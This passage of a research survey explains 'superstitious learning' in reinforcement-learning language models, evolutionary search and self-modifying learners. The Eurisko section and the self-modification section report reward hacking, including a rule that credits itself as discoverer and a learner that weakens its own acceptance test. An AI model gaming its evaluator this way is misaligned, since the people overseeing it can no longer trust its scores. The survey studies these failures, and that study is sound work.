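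A planner uses a simulator of the game to try out sequences of moves before each choice. It makes mistakes when the better outcome is further ahead than it can search. A2C has no simulator and chooses moves using a policy learned in training, so its mistakes depend on what it happened to do during training and what followed.

The clearest candidate for superstition is an agent trained on a game called Invest, in which a player can give up points now for a larger sum later. The agent went to a corner to wait for its payout. If the payout depends only on time, standing in the corner has a contingency of zero, yet the agent was standing there when rewards arrived. The third condition is harder to establish, because an agent with nothing else to do loses nothing by waiting in a corner. The habit would matter only if it kept the agent from finding a better use of the time.

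Other failures in these games are not superstitious learning. In DeceptiCoins, nearby coins lead the player away from a larger reward further off. The coins do raise the score, so an agent that settles for them makes the same mistake as an organisation in Levitt and March's competency trap.

### Cues that trigger needless searches

The maze agents produced the misleading correlation themselves, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted one in the training data. Their experiment therefore tests how training reinforces a coincidence, not how the coincidence arises. They let a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search the web or run Python code while answering questions. Of the 1,000 training questions, 500 were factual and usually called for a search, and 500 were mathematical and usually called for code. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, whichever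 tools it used.

In each training run, Yang and colleagues added a short piece of text, or cue, to every question of one kind. Three of the cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook. None of the cues affected whether a question needed a tool. After training, the model answered each test question with and without the cue, and the researchers measured the cue's effect as the difference in tool use.

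The web-index label had the largest effect. In a model trained with the label on the factual questions, adding it to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. On the harder DeepMath problems, the rate rose from 2.7 to 22.6 per cent. In models trained without any cue, the label raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

The programming cues had no comparable effect when they accompanied the mathematical questions. They raised Python use on factual questions by at most five points, and differences were about as large in models trained without cues.

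Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the model had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 per cent, while its accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. They argue that a cue can become linked only to a skill that training has already made reliable.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the two sets of cues, because the programming cues might have been weaker. Search cues on mathematical training questions still produced no needless use of Python. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searching by no more than 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning matters as well as the model's skill. But nobody tested a programming cue on a coding task the model had mastered. The evidence that skill matters therefore comes from one tool the model learned to use and one it did not, with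 a single training run for each condition.

The strength of the correlation mattered too. For the answer-tag cue, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that were factual:

| Cued questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90 per cent | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80 per cent | 11.7 | 8.4 |
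| 70 per cent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 per cent | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, training contained no cued mathematical questions, so it provided no evidence against the cue. The habit still formed when two in ten cued questions were mathematical, but not when three in ten were. The sharp change between 70 and 80 per cent may be specific to this cue and this amount of training.

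A reward for correct answers does little to discourage needless searches, because the model can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches on mathematical problems fell to almost zero, with or without the cue, with little or no loss of accuracy. The published results for this penalty cover only mathematical problems, which require almost no searches, so they do not show how often the model still searched when it needed to.

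The model was right to learn to search on factual questions. Its mistake was the rule "search when the cue is present", which earned rewards in training although the cue contributed nothing to them. This meets the first two conditions, but the third only partly. Needless searches go uncorrected because the model usually gets the reward anyway, but unlike the maze agent, it had no influence over which situations it met. The experimenters kept the questions that would have exposed the mistake out of the training set.

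### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave language models rewards that had nothing to do with their answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, write 16 answers to each training question, and rewarded each answer at random with a probability of one half. After 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

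Random rewards given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 produced similar improvements at different speeds, while a probability of zero necessarily changed nothing. The effect depended heavily on the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program partway through an answer and then makes up the program's output, because it cannot run code. Before the extra training, it did this in 65 per cent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6 per cent. Across reward types, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3 per cent of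 the average gain.

Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect, raising its accuracy by 15 points without any training. So the model need not have learned any mathematics from the coin tosses. They made an existing habit more common, and in this model that habit was associated with correct answers.

In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, warns that a faulty answer-checking program can push a model towards whatever the training algorithm happens to favour, and the model's scores may still go up. He also notes that academic experiments of this kind use far less computing power than the leading companies do, so a finding that training only brings out existing habits may not hold at larger scale.

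### The clipping explanation

Random rewards favour no behaviour over any other, so on average they should push the model in no direction at all. Shao and colleagues proposed that the direction comes from a safety limit in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

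The training algorithm then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. With random rewards, the average advantage is zero, so the model's habits should only drift.

The algorithm takes several update steps on each batch of answers, eight in this experiment. It keeps track of R, the ratio between a word's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. To prevent large jumps, a positive advantage stops having any effect once R is above 1.2, and a negative one stops once R is below 0.8. This is *clipping*. Let μ be the average positive push that random rewards would give without the limit, which equals the average negative push in size. The average push on R is then:

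- +μ if R is below 0.8, because only positive advantages still work
- 0 if R is between 0.8 and 1.2, because the two kinds cancel
- −μ if R is above 1.2, because only negative advantages still work

Clipping pulls a word's probability back when it has moved too far, but it limits increases for rare words more than for common ones. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it back down. As a result, the model increasingly favors the words it already used most.

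Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Neither code reasoning nor accuracy then rose reliably over 650 steps, although individual runs went up or down by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper, but presented clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

An independent experiment by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues supports part of this account. They compared four training algorithms on the same Qwen model under random rewards. The two that follow the true policy gradient left accuracy flat. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it on one random seed and lowered it on another. They also gave the algorithms a choice between two equally good acts, the problem that began the previous section. GRPO favoured whichever act was more likely at the start, while a plain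 policy gradient did not. GRPO's bias would therefore make an existing habit more likely to win than it would be under drift alone.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping did not cause the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of words. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculate that the clipping correction is at most one-seventeenth the size of the rest of the update.

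That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the rest of the update is noise, which mostly cancels out over time, while a small push in one direction accumulates. If the push were steady and a seventeenth of the size of the noise, its total would match the noise's after about 17², or 289, updates. The runs without clipping are harder to dismiss, but Shao and colleagues also saw some of their own runs without clipping improve and attributed this to luck. The two groups disagree partly about how to interpret a few very erratic training runs.

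### Contaminated tests and strong models

A rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the main evidence. When shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards might then help Qwen retrieve what it had memorised.

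*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found the same difference, with clear gains on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. The study also suggests that the usual starting score is too low, because the official chat format lowers the Qwen model's score before reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adapting to the format.

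Shao's own results fit this account fairly well. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data was collected, the rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards either. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before the training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may have seen the same test problems, did not improve in the same way. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, improved on old AIME problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that only strong models benefit.

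To explain why, they calculate how much credit correct answers lose when rewards are random instead of accurate. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a model that is usually right loses less. This explains why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total credit of exactly n(G − n)/G above the group average. Random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's strength, so they do not favour correct answers overall.

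*Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds agreement that a strong existing tendency can outweigh the reward signal, and that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), from the same month, focuses on the starting model rather than the reward. It covers random-reward training of OLMo-2, one of the families that had seemed not to respond. Two versions of the model trained on the same answers and the same random rewards changed by different amounts. In another test, which used strings of random tokens as questions, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that random updates can strengthen a useful behaviour only if the model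 already produces it in response to the prompt.

Coin-toss rewards give every behaviour a contingency of zero, so any behaviour they strengthen meets the second condition for superstitious learning. The third condition is also met, since a model that writes code in 95 per cent of its answers rarely produces any other kind, and random rewards could not correct the habit if it did. Whether the first is met depends on the mechanism, because Skinner's account requires chance rewards to cause the strengthening. If clipping explains the growth of code reasoning, the habit spread mainly because it was already common, and less because of which answers happened to be rewarded.

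The habit still counts as superstitious even though it improved test scores, because Qwen received no more reward for writing code than for anything else. In other models the same habit went with worse answers. Before the experiment, OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, and 21 per cent of those were correct. Of the rest, only about ten answers, 40 per cent were correct. Rewarding correct answers reduced the habit, but when answers were rewarded merely for being in the required format, the habit did not decrease and accuracy fell. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as a routine control, so that researchers can tell whether a model has learned a new skill or is using an old habit more often.

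### Lucky answers and useless steps

Accurate rewards can also reinforce steps that did not contribute to success. Because GRPO credits every word of a correct answer equally, it reinforces a pointless step in the reasoning as much as the step that solved the problem. If the pointless step is just as common in wrong answers, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average, and its frequency only drifts randomly.

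A guess can earn the same credit as sound reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) separates the two with a simple formula:

chance of a correct answer = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

Suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers to a question with four options, and it can work out the answer only 5 per cent of the time. If it guesses otherwise, 25 per cent of its guesses are right, so its total success rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29 per cent. About five in six of its correct answers are then lucky guesses, and the reward strengthens the reasoning that came before them even though that reasoning did not produce the answer.

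GRPO magnifies the effect of a lucky answer when success is rare. If eight of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, which gives that answer an advantage of 3.87. A single fluke therefore moves the model almost four times as far as a correct answer in the first case. The problem is small for open-answer math questions, because a guess is very unlikely to be right. Where guessing is easy, later failures of the same bad reasoning will normally weaken it again, so most flukes are ordinary noise.

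Some methods train a model without correct answers, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined how often such votes are right by having a small Qwen model answer each MATH-500 problem 64 times. Very common answers were usually correct and rare ones usually wrong. Answers of middling frequency could be either, and they produced most of the false rewards. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes it more common and so more likely to win the next one. This loop is as hard to correct as a superstition, but it doesn't meet the second condition, because giving the popular answer does raise the chance of reward. The fault is in the evaluator, which judges the model's answers by what the model itself says most often.

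## Chance in adaptive search

An adaptive search program looks for a good design, such as a delivery route or the shape of an aerial, by scoring candidates and then generating more like the ones that scored well. High scores act as rewards, but they strengthen a way of generating candidates rather than a single action. A few lucky comparisons can therefore lead the program to stop generating some kinds of candidate.

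### One probability for each choice

*Estimation-of-distribution algorithms* describe a candidate as a row of yes-or-no choices, written as 1s and 0s. In the simplest versions, the program stores one number per choice, the probability p that the next candidate will have a 1 there. The *compact genetic algorithm* starts with every p at 0.5 and repeats three steps:

1. Generate two candidates from the current probabilities.
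2. Score both.
3. Wherever the two differ, move p by 1/K towards the value in the higher-scoring candidate.

The user sets K. Suppose K is 100, the two candidates are 1011 and 1101, and the first scores higher. They differ on the second and third choices, so the probabilities for those choices become 0.49 and 0.51, while the other two stay at 0.5. Perhaps only the third choice affected the score, but the second probability changes by the same amount.

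Consider a choice that never affects the score. The winner has a 1 there and the loser a 0 with chance p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same chance, because other choices decide which candidate wins. So p rises and falls equally often:

expected change in p = p(1 − p)/K − p(1 − p)/K = 0

average squared change in p = 2p(1 − p)/K²

As with the reward-inaction learner, the expected value of p(1 − p) falls by the average squared change:

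expected new value of p(1 − p) = (1 − 2/K²) · p(1 − p)

It halves about every 0.35K² steps, or 3,500 when K = 100. This ignores the borders many practical versions use to keep p slightly away from 0 and 1. Without borders, p eventually reaches 0 or 1 because its steps never shrink. Every candidate then has the same value for that choice, so later comparisons can't move p. Starting from 0.5, p takes about 0.69K² steps on average to reach 0 or 1, or 6,900 when K = 100, and is equally likely to end at either.

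Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, prove that this time is of order K² and averages at most 4K². The average time before p first leaves the range from 1/4 to 3/4 is also of order K². They obtain similar results for two related algorithms. The *univariate marginal distribution algorithm*, or UMDA, generates many candidates in each round and resets each p to the share of 1s among the best μ of them. A neutral choice then takes on the order of μ rounds to become fixed. *Population-based incremental learning* moves p only a fraction ρ of the way to that share, which lengthens the time to order μ/ρ². With ρ = 0.1, drift is about a hundred times slower.

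A larger K also slows useful learning, but much less than it slows drift. If one choice alone decides which candidate wins, the expected change in p is 2p(1 − p)/K, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 2.3K steps. Doubling K doubles this time but quadruples the time drift takes.

Few choices are so decisive. Suppose there are 100 choices and the score is simply the number of 1s. At the start, when two candidates differ on a particular choice, the one with the 1 wins only about 56 per cent of the time. If the advantage stayed that small, the chance of p ending at 0, the wrong value, would be:

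| K | Chance of fixing the wrong value |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 24 per cent |
| 20 | about 9 per cent |
| 100 | about 1 in 80,000 |

The true risks are somewhat lower, because the advantage grows as the other choices settle.

For a search with D choices and a budget of F score evaluations, Doerr and Zheng recommend

K ≥ 4 · √(F · ln(20D))

With probability at least 90 per cent, no neutral choice then leaves the middle range before the budget runs out, and no choice with a consistently better value drifts out of that range in the wrong direction. For 100 choices and 100,000 evaluations, K should be about 3,500. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) argues for setting K slightly too large rather than too small, because this lengthens the search only slightly, whereas drift can do serious damage.

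Doerr and Zheng (2020), in *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm*, describe a version of the compact genetic algorithm that does not require users to set K. It finds a suitable K by itself, and it abandons runs that drift has probably trapped and restarts the search.

Two papers from 2025 extend the theory to choices with more than two options. If a choice has ten options, each starts with a probability of 0.1, so a smaller drop can eliminate a good option. *A Runtime Analysis of the Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized LeadingOnes* gives limits on drift in this setting, and *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm* tightens them for one test problem.

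### Hitchhiking

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates instead of a list of probabilities. It copies high-scoring candidates more often, splices pairs together (*crossover*) and occasionally flips a bit (*mutation*). Because it copies whole stretches of a successful candidate, useless or harmful features can spread along with useful ones, an effect called *hitchhiking*.

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, came across it in a problem they had designed to suit genetic algorithms. Each candidate had 64 bits, in eight blocks of eight. A block of eight 1s earned 8 points, and an incomplete block earned nothing. Completing both blocks in a neighbouring pair earned a bonus of 16 points, completing a half earned 32 and completing the whole string earned 64. The researchers expected the bonuses for pairs and halves to guide the search.

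These bonuses slowed the algorithm down. In 50 runs with a population of 128, it took an average of 590 generations to find the perfect string when all the bonuses were included, and 427 when those for pairs and halves were removed. The standard errors were 50 and 34 generations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A string that completes the first two blocks scores 32 points, 8 for each block and a 16-point bonus for the pair, while a string with one complete block elsewhere scores 8. Copies of the first string take over the population within a few generations, carrying whatever 0s that string has in its other blocks. Strings that had completed one of those blocks become rare or die out, and the search has to discover the block again. Mitchell and her colleagues saw this when they plotted how common each block was over time. Without the pair bonus, the leading string scores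 only 16, so its copies spread more slowly.

The 0s meet all three conditions for superstitious learning. They became more common after success, they contributed nothing to it, and their spread removed the alternatives. Mutation can still change them, but it flips each bit with a probability of only 0.005 per generation, and a block adds no fitness until all eight bits are right. Hitchhiking can be much faster than drift because a real advantage drives the spread.

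Mitchell, Holland and Forrest's *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* compares a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on a version of the problem that rewarded only the eight blocks. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations. A simple *hill climber*, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls, needed 6,179. The other two hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, never found the answer within 256,000 evaluations.

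In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference between the hill climbers to the acceptance of ties. The successful hill climber keeps changes that don't affect fitness, so the bits in unfinished blocks continue to vary instead of settling early. They blame hitchhiking "at least in part" for the genetic algorithm's slowness. An idealised method that saves every completed block and redraws all the other bits would need only about 700 evaluations, but it would have to know in advance which blocks mattered.

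Mitchell and colleagues reduced hitchhiking by using a population of 2,000, making the rewards for progress more even and putting 24 irrelevant bits between blocks. The population then kept examples of all eight blocks throughout each run. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so the effect of each is unclear. Such measures have limits, since weak selection or frequent mutation can also cause a population to lose useful blocks.

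Crossover can also be redesigned to pass on an advantage without the rest of the string. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) describes an algorithm that transfers the useful part of one candidate to another while preserving their other differences. It solved a standard test problem faster than a limit that had seemed hard for genetic algorithms to beat.

Hitchhiking is also a concern in newer systems such as *evolutionary coding agents*, which use language models to rewrite programs and keep the versions that score well. One rewrite can contain several unrelated edits, so a higher score alone doesn't show which of them helped. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) introduces EvoReplay, a method for reconstructing earlier points in a search and rerunning them with parts removed or changed. Removing an edit shows whether it contributed to the improvement.

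### Searches that change their own step size

Many searches adjust numbers, such as the length and angle of each part of a machine, by making random changes and keeping those that help. The typical size of a change is the *step size*. Large steps are useful for finding a promising region and small steps for refining a design within it, so the best step size changes during the search.

In the 1970s the engineer Ingo Rechenberg introduced a rule that increases the step size if more than a fifth of recent changes improved the design and decreases it if fewer did. This often speeds up the search, but Rudolph (2001) proves in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* that such a rule can trap the search permanently.

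Rudolph considers a search that has reached a *local optimum*, a design that no small change can improve, while a better design lies some distance away. The search accepts only improvements, so it must reach the better region in a single jump. Every failed attempt shortens the steps, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed.

Suppose the first jump has a 5 per cent chance of success, and each failure reduces the chance by a tenth of its current value. The chances of success on all the jumps add up to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Because this sum is finite, the search may never escape, and in this example it stays trapped forever about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance stayed at 5 per cent, the search would certainly escape, after 20 jumps on average.

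The proof covers changes drawn from the normal distribution and the Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps much more often. It assumes each number in the design changes independently. Rudolph expects the result to hold without this assumption, and sees no reason why searches that sometimes accept worse designs should be safer.

This trap resembles the hot stove effect more than Skinner's account of the pigeons. Failure discourages long steps, so the search then makes too few of them to find one that works. No accidental reward strengthens the short steps.

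One remedy is to shorten the steps so slowly that the chances of escape add up to infinity, but the search then takes much longer to refine a design. Rudolph suggested keeping the usual rule and adding an occasional change whose typical size stays fixed. This requires little extra computation and guarantees an eventual escape, although he did not know whether it would help in practice.

The adjustment rule can also have a built-in bias. Some searches multiply the step size by a random factor and use selection to keep the sizes that work. The usual *log-normal* factor is as likely to be above 1 as below it, but its average is above 1. Omeradzic and Beyer show in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* that such a bias can stop the step size from adapting on a test function with many local optima, so the search never converges. They propose drawing the sizes from a normal distribution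 instead.

*Improving population size adapting CMA-ES algorithm on step-size blow-up* (2025) reports a related fault in a method that adapts both its step size and the number of candidates per round. A correction meant to account for larger populations kept lengthening the steps, which prevented the search from settling on a design. Removing the correction made the search settle too early, so the paper keeps a limited form of it. In both cases the rule itself causes the error even without lucky results, much as in the clipping account of GRPO.

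### Operators that succeed early

A search may have several ways of making a new candidate, called *operators*, such as swapping two stops on a delivery route or reversing a stretch of it. *Adaptive operator selection* gives more trials to operators that have produced improvements.

Early results can mislead because a poor starting design is easy to improve. *An Adaptive Variable Neighborhood Search* (2026) makes this point about planning routes for disaster relief. Operators' scores can become unstable early on if the program updates them after every use, so it updates them after a longer stretch of search and blends the new results with the old scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Automated Operator Portfolio for Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) notes that an operator's early success can also be real but temporary.

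Thierens, in *An Adaptive Pursuit Strategy for Allocating Operator Probabilities*, compares two ways of choosing operators. Both keep an estimate Q of each operator's reward and update it after each use:

new Q = Q + α · (latest reward − Q)

*Probability matching* then chooses operators in proportion to their estimates, except that each one keeps a minimum probability P_min. With m operators, the probability of choosing operator i is

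P_i = P_min + (1 − m · P_min) · Q_i / (sum of all Q)

This rule limits the effect of early luck but makes little use of real differences between operators. If one operator always earns 10 and another always earns 9, a minimum probability of 0.1 results in selection probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48.

*Adaptive pursuit* favours the operator with the highest estimate much more strongly. After each trial, it moves that operator's probability a fraction β of the way towards the maximum, and every other probability the same fraction of the way towards the minimum. In this example, the better operator ends with a probability of 0.9 and the worse one with 0.1.

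The minimum probability is essential. Suppose both estimates start at 1, both probabilities start at 0.5, and α and β are 0.8, as in some of Thierens's tests. If the search happens to try the worse operator first, that operator's estimate rises to 7.4 while the other stays at 1. Without a minimum, the better operator's probability then falls to 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004, and there is an 88 per cent chance that the search never tries it. Since the worse operator goes first half the time, about 44 per cent of searches never use the better one. With a minimum of 0.1, two trials raise the better operator's estimate to 9.64, which is higher than the worse operator's estimate can go. Those two trials take at most about 20 steps on average.

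A minimum selection probability makes the search keep using operators even when there is good reason to think they are worse. Thierens tested five operators with average rewards of 1 to 5 and randomly reassigned the rewards every 200 steps. With a minimum probability of 0.1 for each operator, the four inferior ones take 40 per cent of the trials even after the search has identified the best one, so the average reward cannot exceed 4. Adaptive pursuit averaged up to 3.96 and probability matching about 3.3, compared with 3 for choosing at random.

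Recent systems limit the effects of luck. *EPOCH* (2026), which uses a language model to invent problem-solving procedures, gives every operator a minimum probability of 0.05. It also keeps each operator's weight, after adjustment for past performance, between half and twice its starting value. If two operators start with equal weights, one can therefore have at most four times the weight of the other, whatever their results.

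*Energy-Aware Metaheuristics* (2026) accounts for uncertainty as well as average improvement. When an operator's results vary widely compared with their average, the search keeps using the alternatives almost equally. Even operators that eventually dominate start with only about 60 per cent of the trials.

It is harder to show that adapting the probabilities improves the search. In *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves programs, operators that won more comparisons tended to gain probability in 13 of the 14 runs where this could be checked. But lucky wins would produce the same correlation, since the system raises an operator's probability after a win. The paper acknowledges that it cannot isolate the benefit of adapting the probabilities without a control run that keeps them fixed.

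### When fixation does harm

A search that fixes a choice that doesn't affect the score has learned superstitiously, but it loses nothing if the choice never comes to matter. Drift may even be worth accepting for speed, as *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (2024) argues for a test problem where preventing drift requires K to grow faster than the number of choices.

Fixation does harm when a choice is neutral at first but matters later. In the test problem *LeadingOnes*, the score is the number of 1s before the first 0, so the fiftieth choice has no effect until the first 49 are all 1s. If this takes 20,000 steps of the compact genetic algorithm with K = 100, drift will almost certainly have fixed the fiftieth choice by then, half the time at 0. If it is fixed at 0, the score can never exceed 49.

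Borders on p make this mistake reversible. If p cannot fall below 0.01, on average at least one candidate in a hundred still has a 1 in the fiftieth position, and the search can learn from it once that bit begins to affect fitness. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) cites results showing that UMDA can solve LeadingOnes efficiently despite drift.

Borders help much less when several choices must change together. The problem *DeceptiveLeadingBlocks* works like LeadingOnes, but with pairs of bits. Two 1s complete a pair, while two 0s score better than one of each. Doerr and Zheng (2019) discuss an earlier proof that, for a range of settings, UMDA's running time on this problem grows exponentially with μ, and suggest drift as the likely cause. If both probabilities in a pair have drifted down to 0.01, only one candidate in 10,000 has both 1s. Candidates with a single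 1 are far more common, but they score worse than those with two 0s, so selection pushes both probabilities back down.

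## Learners that change their own procedure

The search programs in the previous section could adjust their step sizes and operators, but the rules for making those adjustments stayed fixed. A self-modifying learner can change those rules too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats all forms of self-modification as actions that change an agent's future policy. The change might be a new setting, an extra rule or a rewritten program.

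### What self-modification adds

A self-modifying learner can strengthen a change to its own procedure because of a coincidence. When an ordinary learner strengthens an act for the same reason, the rest of its procedure stays the same and may later expose the mistake.

When a learner changes its own procedure, it can also change what data it gathers. Suppose a learner makes 100 choices a day and uses ten of them to try acts it doesn't currently prefer. For now, all its acts give the same reward on average, so exploring neither raises nor lowers its average reward. One day it switches exploration off, rewards happen to be high, and it keeps the new setting. It then sticks to all its current habits because it no longer tries the alternatives.

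A change can also affect credit assignment. Suppose a robot's battery starts charging three steps after it presses a button. The robot used to share the credit among its last five acts, so pressing the button got some of it. It then tries crediting only the last act, does well that day by luck, and keeps the new method. Pressing the button now gets no credit, and whatever the robot did just before charging began gets all of it. The robot can therefore form many superstitions about its acts because of one superstition about its method.

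Finally, a change can affect how the learner judges later changes. Suppose a learner that passes half its tasks adopts any change with which it passes at least 60 per cent of 100 test tasks. A useless change gets through 2.8 per cent of the time. The learner then shortens the test to ten tasks, happens to do well afterwards and so keeps the shorter test. Useless changes now get through 38 per cent of the time.

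The definition of superstitious learning still applies if we treat using the changed procedure as the "act". But the contingency between that act and the outcome is harder to measure, because the learner usually runs only one version of itself at a time.

### Eurisko's rules

Lenat (1983) gives some early examples in *EURISKO*. His program, Eurisko, stored its rules of thumb in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one rule could examine, alter or create another. Each rule had a worth between 0 and 1,000, reflecting how useful it had been, and other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules of higher worth.

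One of the first rules Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see what made it so good. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was reward hacking, as with the robot that covers its camera, because adding the name actually raised the rule's score. In an *omission trial*, the learner deliberately leaves out an act to see whether the reward still comes. Here, that test would only confirm that adding the name works. The evaluator was at fault because it gave credit for a name on a list.

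Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard. Lenat therefore left the learning rule alone and changed the evaluator's surroundings by adding a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

A superstitious rule would have gained worth from successes it did not cause. Eurisko could have acquired one in its simulation of biological evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest left mutated offspring. When particular changes in two traits happened to occur together in improved animals, Eurisko made a rule that future mutations should tend to change both. Some pairs made sense, such as a weaker ability to fight and a keener sense of nearby predators. The animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly under these rules, so the rules as a whole were useful.

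The same method could easily have turned a coincidence into a rule. Suppose faster legs help an animal, coat colour makes no difference, and half of all mutated animals get a darker coat. Five animals improved by faster legs will all have darker coats one time in 32. With 20 irrelevant traits like coat colour, there is a 47 per cent chance that all five share a change in at least one.

Suppose the resulting rule darkens the coat in nine out of ten animals whose legs get faster. These animals will do well because of their legs, and the rule about coats will seem to work. Few animals will have faster legs without darker coats, so there will be little evidence against the rule. The rule therefore meets all three conditions for superstitious learning. This is another case of hitchhiking, but here the useless feature has become part of the procedure that generates new candidates.

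Eurisko had some protection against such errors when it designed fleets for *Traveller*, a war game whose national tournament it won in 1981 and 1982. After each simulated battle, it proposed several rules that would have favoured the winning fleet and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit those battles, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, which separated features that had merely occurred together.

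Eurisko could still attribute a result to the wrong feature. Energy guns did badly in the simulations mainly because ships could carry enough armour to stop them. Eurisko instead produced the rule that a weapon unable to hit at one of the possible ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considered this a good rule reached by mistake, so a wrong explanation can still lead to a useful action.

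Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. It was itself machine-made, and by luck Eurisko deleted it among the first. With 20 machine-made rules and a random order of deletion, such a rule would on average remove nine or ten others before itself. Once a rule is deleted, Eurisko can no longer discover that it was useful, much as a learner in the hot stove effect can't discover that an abandoned act was useful. Lenat does not say what evidence, if any, had produced the rule, so we can't tell whether it was superstitious.

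Eurisko responded more cautiously to another mistake, in which it tried to generalise a rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the rule's conditions. The new version seemed relevant much more often but never was, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade only replacing "and" with "or" in a condition, while another forbade any change to the main connecting word. Because a single failure could not show how general the lesson should be, Eurisko gave each new rule only some chance of being obeyed, which kept the alternatives in use, and recorded the results. It eventually kept the narrow rule and a variant of one other.

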